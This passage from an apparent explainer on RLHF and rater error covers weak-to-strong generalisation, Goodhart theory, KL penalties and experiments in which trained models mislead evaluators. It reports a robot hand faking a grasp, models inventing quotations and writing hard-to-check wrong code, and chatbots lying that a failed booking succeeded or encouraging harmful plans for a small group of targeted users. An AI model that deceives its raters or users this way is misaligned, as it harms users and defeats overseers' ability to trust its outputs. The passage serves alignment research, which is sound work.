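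The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely. On 22 standard language tasks, each converted to a choice between two answers, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%.

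The reward-model result looks closest to the subject of item 20, but the "correct" labels in that task were human preferences. The experiment therefore measured how well a student could avoid repeating a small model's errors in predicting those preferences, and it can't show whether any model avoided repeating the humans' own errors. Burns and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of the reward models and did not train a policy against them.

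Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewards a student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradict the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but small students did slightly worse. No method worked in every setting, and the researchers concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than their raters.

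### How many errors the students copied

The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. On a task with two possible answers, a student that was always right would agree with a supervisor with 60% accuracy 60% of the time. In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, which requires agreeing on some wrong answers.

Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on the reward-model task and 15 on the language tasks. Finding that moment required correct labels, which developers wouldn't have in the cases that matter. Using weak labels to choose when to stop lost about 10 of the 15 points on the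 language tasks.

Wentworth used the published graphs to estimate roughly how much the copying mattered in one language-task setting. He put the supervisor's accuracy at 60%. Where the supervisor was right, the student agreed with it about 90% of the time, so the student introduced new errors on about 6% of all questions. Where the supervisor was wrong, agreement varied a lot with the student's size, and he chose a middle value of 70%, which gives repeated errors on 28% of all questions. By this estimate, the student was wrong 34% of the time, and 28 of those 34 percentage points were errors it shared with its supervisor. Wentworth concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance.

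Another commenter objected that a student can share its supervisor's errors without having copied them. Some questions are hard for every model, and two similar models would miss many of the same ones even if both had trained on correct labels. When the student and supervisor are about the same size, this could explain nearly all of their agreement on wrong answers. Separating the two causes requires comparing the student with the same model trained on correct labels.

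That comparison can be made using the performance gap. Wentworth's student is right 66% of the time, 6 points better than its supervisor. If those 6 points are a quarter of the gap, which was typical for plain training with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the same model would reach 84% with correct labels. Of the student's 34% error rate, 16 points would then remain even with correct labels, and the weak labels would account for the other 18. This estimate mixes figures for students of different sizes, so it is no more exact than Wentworth's. It suggests that he overstated the share of errors due to the weak labels, though that share could still be more than half.

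Alex Turner pointed out that, in the same graphs, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them and nobody stopped their training early. If better learners always learned systematic errors more faithfully, the larger students should have repeated more of them. Turner counted this as evidence against item 20, as he had the experiments on label noise.

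Turner and Wentworth can both be right about the numbers, because copying can greatly reduce a student's accuracy and still become less common as students get larger. For item 20, the important question is whether this decline would hold for human raters. That depends on why copying declined.

### Errors that are easy to predict

Burns and colleagues suspected that large models have difficulty imitating the mistakes of small ones. Pretraining gives a large model a great deal of training in predicting what people will say and none in predicting what a small model will get wrong, so a future model may imitate human errors much more easily.

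They tested this by making the supervisor's errors easier to predict. In one experiment, they added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked what the student thought. The student could then copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. With plain training, students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. Even with the confidence term, recovery fell from around 80% to under 5%, though a few tasks did much better.

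Another experiment used science questions and very simple classifiers. The supervisor could use only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its judgments exactly. Students were barely more accurate than these supervisors. When the researchers instead randomly flipped correct labels until they were equally inaccurate, students were much more accurate than their labels. The researchers then added random flips to the judgments of one of the predictable supervisors. Students trained on these labels were about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so they overcame the random errors but not the systematic ones.

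This fits item 20 well, because Yudkowsky's claim is about errors with a short description. Burns and colleagues tested such an error by flipping the labels of the longest examples in a data set. Student models learned this error much faster than the errors of a real weak model with the same accuracy. The examples were not ratings of chatbot answers, but human raters might also make errors tied to length.

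Two other results favour the optimists. The image experiment used students that had never seen a label before, so students can outperform their supervisors even when pretraining didn't show them the task's answers. Training on weak labels also did not erase the correct concept. Burns and colleagues trained models on weak labels, then used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the models' internal states. The classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on models without the weak training and 82% for models fully trained on correct labels. Training on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the internal states, even though the models' own outputs were less accurate. To make use of this, a developer would still need some correct labels or another way to recognise the right concept.

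Later theory also treats close imitation as the problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on a student's errors, and traces the main limits to the quality of the supervisor and to the training objective, which pushes the student to match the weak labels. It advises against training the student for too long. For tasks with numerical outputs, the paper also proves that, under certain assumptions,

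student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.25. If the student copies its supervisor perfectly, the disagreement is zero, so the guaranteed improvement is also zero. The guarantee depends on the assumptions, because without them a student could also disagree with its supervisor by making new mistakes.

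The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that any good learner reproduces its raters' errors. Students in these experiments often did better than their labels, but mainly where the errors were hard for them to predict or where training didn't fit the labels too closely. Human errors may be easier for large language models to predict than a small model's errors, and the main experiments don't cover that case.

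### Raters who make no errors

Better labels would reduce the advantage of copying raters' judgments. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. The operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets some of these cases wrong. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar idea for chatbots, in which someone deliberately introduces a flaw into an answer. The altered version is then very probably worse than the original, whether or not a rater would notice the flaw.

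In the vault, this rules out a simulator of the observer but not a simulator of someone who thinks of every trick a person could. If AI assistants help the operator devise and label tricks that no unaided person would understand, training could still produce a simulator of a person with that help. Each improvement in the labels rules out one simulator, but a simulator of a better-informed person fits the new labels just as well.

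Tyre asked whether the problem would disappear if raters were omniscient. Wentworth answered roughly yes, because pursuing high ratings would no longer earn more reward than pursuing what the ratings stand for. But he added that training would then leave open whether the AI ends up wanting happy humans or wanting ratings that indicate happy humans. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same ambiguity in a system that answers questions. If its training answers contain no mistakes, the system has no reason to prefer telling the truth over telling people what they believe, so which one it learns is effectively random.

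Tyre asked how the two goals could lead to different outputs if the raters know everything. Wentworth replied that the goals lead to the same outputs during training but may generalise differently afterwards. For example, a deployed system might be able to change the stored ratings. The changed ratings would no longer be an omniscient person's judgments, so a system whose goal is high ratings has a reason to change them, while a system whose goal is for people to be happy does not. Tyre and Wentworth agreed that this is a separate problem from biased ratings.

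When the raters are always right, neither rule needs any corrections in the earlier calculation, so additional votes never favor one rule over the other. The result then depends on which rule is simpler for the learning method or which one it happens to find first.

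## How optimisation concentrates on rating errors

The third premise is that optimising for ratings favours the outputs that raters misjudge. This needs an argument, because one would expect a slightly wrong reward to cause only slightly wrong behaviour. If raters judge most answers correctly, a model trained on their ratings might give mostly correct answers.

### Approximation and generalisation

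In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, John Wentworth accepts that optimising a reward that is nearly right on every output gives a nearly optimal result. Suppose the reward r differs from the true reward R* by at most ε on every output. Let A be the output with the highest r, which a perfect optimiser would choose, and let B be the output with the highest R*. Then R*(A) is at least r(A) − ε, r(A) is at least r(B), and r(B) is at least R*(B) − ε, so R*(A) is at least R*(B) − 2ε. If scores run from 0 to 10 and no error exceeds 0.1, the true reward of A is at most 0.2 below the best possible.

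The proof fails if the error is small only on average. A reward that is exact on 999 outputs in 1,000 and overrates the last one by 10 points has an average error of 0.01, but an optimiser that can find the last output will probably choose it. Wentworth sums this up by saying that Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target) is about generalisation, not approximation. A developer who checks a reward model on typical outputs learns its average error, which is a poor guide to what happens under strong optimisation. For bad outputs, only overrating causes this problem, because the optimiser avoids a bad output whether its reward is accurate or too low.

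A commenter on the dialogue gave an example of a rating that is harmless until someone optimises for it. Most people, when asked, say there is no limit to what we should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia. Nobody acts on this answer, so it does little harm, but an AI that took it literally would spend everything on one child and leave nothing for the others.

Tyre doubted that approximation was so harmless. At 20, Tyre tried to maximise the number of pages read per day and predictably drifted towards light, fast books, which are hardly exotic. But the measure still failed on them. Page counts were a tolerable guide among the books Tyre used to read and a bad guide to light ones. A measure can fail on quite ordinary cases, as long as there was little reason to seek them out before it became a target.

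Tyre's other doubt was about data. A trillion examples of happy and unhappy situations might pin down every feature that matters, even in a very unfamiliar future. Tyre wouldn't mind if an AI trained on them decided that happy people could just as well be computer emulations, but would be horrified if it produced figures that act happy without being conscious. Tyre thought enough examples might rule that out. Wentworth agreed that an AI aiming at such a concept of happiness might turn out all right. But for the reasons given earlier, he doubted that training on ratings would produce one, and more examples from the same raters wouldn't help.

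### Picking the best of many samples

Suppose one answer in 1,000 fools the rater into giving it the top score, and the rest all score lower. A single answer then has a 0.1% chance of fooling the rater. If developers use best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest rating, the chance of keeping an answer that fools the rater is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for n = 100, 63% for n = 1,000 and more than 99.99% for n = 10,000.

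Selection alone turns a rare rating error into the usual result. The rater still judges 99.9% of random outputs correctly, and the model hasn't learned anything about the rater.

Training has a similar effect, which Tyre described as adverse selection. Training penalises the misrepresentations that raters catch and rewards the ones they miss, so the ones that survive are increasingly hard to catch. Tyre considered avoiding this by having people rate a fixed collection of outcomes, so that the AI never gets feedback on its own outputs, but concluded that an AI trained on the resulting reward model would learn to game that model.

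Training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces, which limits how far optimisation concentrates on rating errors. A run with 100,000 samples will contain about 100 instances of a one-in-1,000 mistake, but has only about a 10% chance of containing a one-in-a-million mistake. But once a model produces a mild version of a trick that exploits a rating error, training makes it more common, and stronger versions may then appear among its variations.

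### Training with a KL penalty

The RLHF objective described earlier, expected r − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref), has an exact solution:

π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) × exp(r(response)/τ).

Many papers write β for τ. For any two responses, the formula multiplies their starting odds by exp(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference in their rewards.

In the drug dose question, 70 of 100 raters preferred the confident wrong answer, so the reward model scored it 0.85 higher than the right one. Suppose the starting model gives the wrong dose 20% of the time and the right dose 80%. The table shows how often the trained model gives the wrong dose, and how often it would if 70 of the 100 raters had preferred the right answer instead.

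| Penalty τ | Wrong dose, if 70% of raters prefer it | Wrong dose, if 30% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.005% |

With a weak penalty, if 70% of raters prefer an answer, the model learns to give it almost every time. This is useful when the majority is right, and it's a large part of why RLHF works, because random errors that leave the right answer ahead have almost no effect on the model's behaviour. But if a systematic error puts the wrong answer ahead, the model gives the wrong answer almost every time.

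The example gives the model only two answers. If it could also state the right dose confidently, raters would probably like that best, and optimisation would favour it. Raters' bias towards confident answers does the most harm when the model doesn't know the right dose, because it can then improve its rating only by sounding more confident.

### True value plus error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the problem in general by writing the reward that a system optimises as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The paper grew out of an online post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which applies the same sum to human ratings, where V is the quality of a plan for AI safety research, U is a person's rating of the plan, and X is the rater's error.

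Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with a given U, the expected true value is

U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the errors have four times the variance of the true values, an output that scores 10 is worth only 2 on average. An output that scores 20 is worth 4 on average, so selecting for higher scores still increases the true value.

The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as is roughly true of personal wealth but not of human height. When V and X are both normal, a very high sum most likely comes from a fair amount of each, whereas when both are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from one enormous value and one ordinary one. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a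 sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher U eventually brings the expected true value back to its starting level. If true value has the heavier tail instead, selecting for higher U selects almost entirely for true value.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. Suppose the starting model's outputs get a reward above t with probability 1/t³ when t is large, so that one output in a billion gets more than 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises the average reward by about 10 or more. Its KL distance from the starting model is only 0.15 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A policy that gets more than 100,000 on one output in 10,000 also raises the average by about 10 or more, with a KL distance of only 0.002 nats. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, each policy's KL distance would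 be about 10 nats.

When the extreme rewards come from error, both policies earn very high rewards but are only about as good as the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that ending up no better than before isn't a catastrophe, and that a company could read the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless. According to the reply, the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill while learning another, and the independence assumption does rule out anything worse than no improvement. The theorem therefore shows how optimisation can be wasted on errors, but not how it could do harm.

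By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent and light-tailed, true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty, provided that V is also light-tailed and has no upper bound.

They tested two open reward models on random strings, and one of them on 16,000 texts from a chat model, to see which case applies in practice. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would move a policy more than 13 nats, and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. These tests don't show how human raters' errors are distributed. A score with a maximum can't be heavy-tailed, so developers could prevent this failure by capping the reward. But capping doesn't stop selection for errors in general, since the rater in the sampling example also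 had a maximum score.

### Errors that depend on true value

The optimistic theorem requires the error X to be independent of the true value V, and critics of the post disputed this assumption. One reviewer agreed that an expert usually judges a research proposal fairly well, but argued that the expert's judgement would stop tracking quality entirely if the proposal were full of superhumanly clever manipulation. Such errors wouldn't behave like random noise added to the proposal's quality. A commenter on Wentworth and Tyre's dialogue objected that X is just what remains after subtracting V from U, so there is no general reason for it to be independent of V. One of the people who proved the theorems replied that the independence assumption was probably the post's biggest weakness, but that writing U as V + X is natural when U includes something V lacks, such as credit for tricking the overseer.

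Assuming only that errors average zero at every level of true value, rather than that they are independent of it, does not guarantee that selecting for higher scores keeps raising true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and raters judge all other outputs perfectly. To score 10 without error, an output needs a true value ten standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 10²³ outputs. A mediocre output with a true value near 1 needs an error of 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, which happens about once in 300,000. Selection for very high scores therefore finds mediocre outputs with large errors. The paper gives the limit of expected true value as 0. It should be 1, because outputs at the top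 of the mediocre range need slightly less error, but true value stops growing in either case.

In this example, perfect ratings for the best outputs make things worse. If raters had made the same random errors about excellent outputs as about mediocre ones, some excellent outputs would also have received inflated scores, and true value would have kept growing. Improving ratings in one region can therefore give errors elsewhere more influence over which outputs get selected.

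Error and true value can also compete for the same resources. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a model in which people care about several features of the world, the reward covers only some of them, and improving any feature takes resources away from the others. An optimiser then sacrifices every feature that the reward leaves out. One commenter on the post noted that this result depends mostly on the assumption about resources, which rules out improvements that help with everything at once. The assumption is realistic where an answer has limited space or a model has limited knowledge, as with the drug dose.

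### Overoptimisation curves

Experiments show that true value can fall, which the theorems for independent errors don't predict. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to write summaries and varied the KL penalty. As the penalty got weaker, the reward model's scores rose, while people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, some summaries had triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Optimising a proxy so far that its score rises while the thing it stands for gets worse is called overoptimisation.

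Human votes were too expensive for measuring the effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised against the proxies and checked the gold model's score along the way. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the gold score followed

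- d(a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In both cases, the score rises to a peak and then falls. Under the first formula, best-of-n sampling has lost its whole gain by the time the KL distance is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose that formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, a KL distance of about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more data made the decline gentler.

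Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. They attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy rewards length past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues also take the decline as a sign that error and true value are not independent.

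In one comparison by Gao and colleagues, a more capable model did not exploit the reward more. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance as that of a policy with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about as large. But they tested only two sizes, and they warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

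*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' second formula also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their model, the achievable gain grows in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL distance. Allowing a distance much beyond log M risks overoptimisation. They tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well. It implies steeply diminishing returns from more data, since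 going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%.

None of these experiments measured rater error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model is right by definition, so a mismatch between people's labels and what people want can't appear. Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model, and Stiennon and colleagues used human preferences as the final test. In the discussion of Davis's dialogue, Wentworth objected to the summarisation result because an evaluation by human raters can't reveal where human raters are wrong. The curves show what happens when a policy exploits the gap between training reward and human reward. If the gap between human reward and true reward behaves the same way, human approval would keep rising while true value fell, and developers who checked by collecting more ratings would see only the rise. Testing this requires real evaluators and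 independently known answers.

The two kinds of error can even justify opposite choices of KL distance. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, more comparisons justify a larger distance, because the reward model predicts the raters better. But more comparisons from the same raters don't reduce the raters' own errors, and a larger distance gives the policy more room to exploit them.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

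Simplicia, the optimist in Davis's dialogue, relies on the KL penalty to keep later training from moving a language model far from a starting point known to be safe. She expects some sycophancy, but a model that spontaneously threatened or bribed its raters would be very far from where it started.

Doomimir, the pessimist, answers that she misunderstands the penalty. The KL distance becomes large when a model often does something that the starting model would almost never do. Text from the internet is full of threats and promises, so the starting model already produces them with some probability, and keeping a model close to it does not rule them out.

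Some arithmetic shows when each of them is right. If the starting model misleads with probability q, a policy that always misleads can be as close to it as ln(1/q) nats. This distance is 1.6 nats if q is 20%, 6.9 if q is one in 1,000, and 13.8 if q is one in a million. Picking the best of 12 samples moves a model about 1.6 nats. With a reward gap of 0.85 and τ at 0.1, misleading answers become the majority if they start out more common than about one in 5,000. With τ at 1, they have to start above about 30%.

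So the penalty protects against behaviour that is very rare in the starting model, unless the reward for it is very large. It protects much less against common faults, and most measured rater biases concern common features of answers, such as an assertive tone or agreement with the reader. It also works better against reward-model errors than against rater errors, because a reward model tends to go wrong on outputs unlike its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy away from those. Raters also misjudge ordinary answers, which the policy can still produce under the penalty.

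Wentworth, writing in Doomimir's voice, added that nobody had derived any safety claim from a bound on KL distance. Another commenter replied that Wentworth's earlier point, that pretraining makes raters' errors easier to predict, gives only the direction of the effect, and that judging whether it matters requires knowing its size. The commenter also said that current systems mostly work.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without a penalty. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL distance than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement, so a given KL distance doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of optimisation. A small, targeted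 change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while the KL distance stays small.

A penalty on chi-squared divergence, which averages the squares of the ratios between new and old probabilities, may do better. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues showing that the difference between proxy and true reward stays bounded if this divergence is limited and the two rewards are sufficiently correlated under the starting model. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that turned a one-in-a-billion output into a one-in-100 output had a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the starting model, but its chi-squared divergence was about 100,000. Limiting chi-squared divergence this strictly also stops a model from learning good behaviour that was rare at the start, so it is mainly useful when the starting model is already capable.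 To apply the theorem to rater errors, developers would also need to know how well ratings correlate with true reward, which they can't learn from the ratings alone.

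## Training runs in which models exploited evaluators' mistakes

More ratings from the same people can't show whether a model has learned to exploit their mistakes. Suppose raters approve 60% of a chatbot's answers before training and 72% afterwards. Either the answers improved or the chatbot got better at making wrong answers look right, and either would produce the same votes. An answer key can distinguish the two. If 55% of the answers were correct both before and after training, the chatbot gained approval without becoming more accurate. The key also lets researchers measure the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept. A rise in that rate is the most direct sign that a model is exploiting raters' errors.

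The answer key doesn't have to be perfect, only more reliable than the ratings used in training. It can come from people with more time, a long list of automatic tests, a simulator that records what happened, or a search of the published literature. Because a key is needed, the evidence covers only tasks where somebody can establish the truth, which leaves out the tasks where raters need the most help.

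### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot was trained to grasp an object using a forerunner of today's RLHF. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. The robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Depth is hard to judge in a flat picture, so evaluators would tend to make the same mistake whenever they saw this pose. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

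The robot hand example is an anecdote about one agent, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. That agent also began by moving at random and had none of a language model's pretraining.

### Wrong answers that convinced more people

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test with real people. They used RLHF to train two 7-billion-parameter language models, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which.

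The reading questions came from QuALITY, a data set whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

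They trained the reading model twice, with different reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human verdicts that Akbir Khan and colleagues had collected, on arguments about such questions, for a 2024 study of debate between language models. The general one was trained on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. No large set of human verdicts existed for programming, so they used the rule described earlier, which rewards any program that passes the two simplest tests.

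The 35 evaluators for the reading task were experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but reading its 3,700 words takes most people about fifteen minutes. The 10 evaluators for the programming task were students who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

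| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, and a developer would have done better to reverse every verdict. (Some of these errors were abstentions, because "not sure" counted as rejecting the answer.)

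Error rates rose for 71% of individual evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't account for the overall increase. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the model for actual correctness. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, since nothing in training rewarded good ones, and many evaluators chose "not sure". Evaluators had the same time limits in the control, so time pressure alone doesn't explain why they approved so many more wrong answers after ordinary training.

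### How the outputs misled people

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions became more plausible. For example, one question was about what would happen if funds moved to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with a vague argument about publishers saving money. Afterwards, it defended the same answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The untrained model also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which exposed its reasoning as unreliable. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and their logical errors were harder to spot.

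In programming, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although these were written after training and the model had never seen them. On one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, but the evaluator caught the error only in the untrained model's program. That program had a separate checking function, where the error was easy to find. The trained model's program had nested loops and no such functions, so the evaluator relied on their own tests, all of which the program passed. Across the sample, wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow.

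Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on these models.

### Passages the model never saw

The reading experiment had a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the experiment's code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage's length. GPT-4o rated the remaining text as insufficient to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument to be scored, with none of the passage.

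Under these conditions, training could do little to make the answers more accurate, but it could make the arguments more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the code with the general reward model, the training reward rose and correctness fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained model had also learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they truncated the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. They conclude that no reward hacking occurred, but their definition requires correctness to fall. Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while correctness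 hardly changed. Nobody has shown the new models' answers to human evaluators.

Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the models for the other two experiments. They expect the task-specific reading experiment to have the same problem. They found that the programming experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read.

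Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper never mentions it, and that a developer who saw this in a real training run would treat it as a bug.

The criticism undermines the claim that standard RLHF has this effect, at least for the reading task. It doesn't invalidate the finding that evaluators, who did have the passages, approved far more wrong answers after training. The reading experiment shows what happens when the model can't find the right answer and the source of its reward can't check its answers. As in the earlier drug-dose example, the model can then raise its rating only by sounding more convincing. Here the cause was a length limit in the code, but questions too hard for both the model and its raters would create the same conditions.

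*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark of political questions, weasel words increased by about 10%, empty rhetoric by about 6%, and unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by about 4% each. These counts are weaker evidence of evaluators' mistakes than an answer key would be, because someone who asks a political question may want a vague answer and would stand by the rating.

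### Training on users' feedback

Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. Carroll had earlier co-led an experiment on training with user feedback.

Companies have good reasons to train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which cost nothing and track what users like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained it to give more replies like the upvoted ones and fewer like the downvoted ones, then ran another round with the updated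 chatbot.

In one of the four settings, the correct answer is known in advance. A user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

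In the other settings, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or attack someone. It left out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking, and it agreed strongly with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model showed almost none of them in most settings and the method could find new behaviour only by random sampling.

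At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of such users to 2% in the therapy-like setting. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Simple arithmetic shows why 2% can be enough. If a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and the 2% upvote only encouragement while the other 98% upvote only sound advice, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.96 and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. One that encourages only the 2% and gives everyone else sound advice averages 1.00, so optimisation favours it. In the earlier dispute about label noise, systematic errors did little damage to a classifier until the wrong label became the most common one. Here the wrong label is rare overall,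 but users in one recognisable group always give it, and a model that can recognise the group can learn a separate rule for it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to steer users away from making one, which the filter was less likely to catch.

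Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users rewarded bad behaviour, the scores did not differ. Adding safety data improved the scores even where the harmful behaviour remained.

The researchers also gave one trained chatbot a private scratchpad to reason in before replying. It almost never decided against giving the harmful advice, and it nearly always justified the advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. If it does, a model can exploit a user's mistakes without explicitly planning to get a high rating.

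The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the users' mistakes into the simulation. The experiment therefore shows how training on such mistakes affects a model, but it doesn't measure how common they are among real people. In the setting about harmful steps such as taking up smoking, users who took the step always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They also note that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual annotator and can exploit only errors that are common among annotators.

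### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

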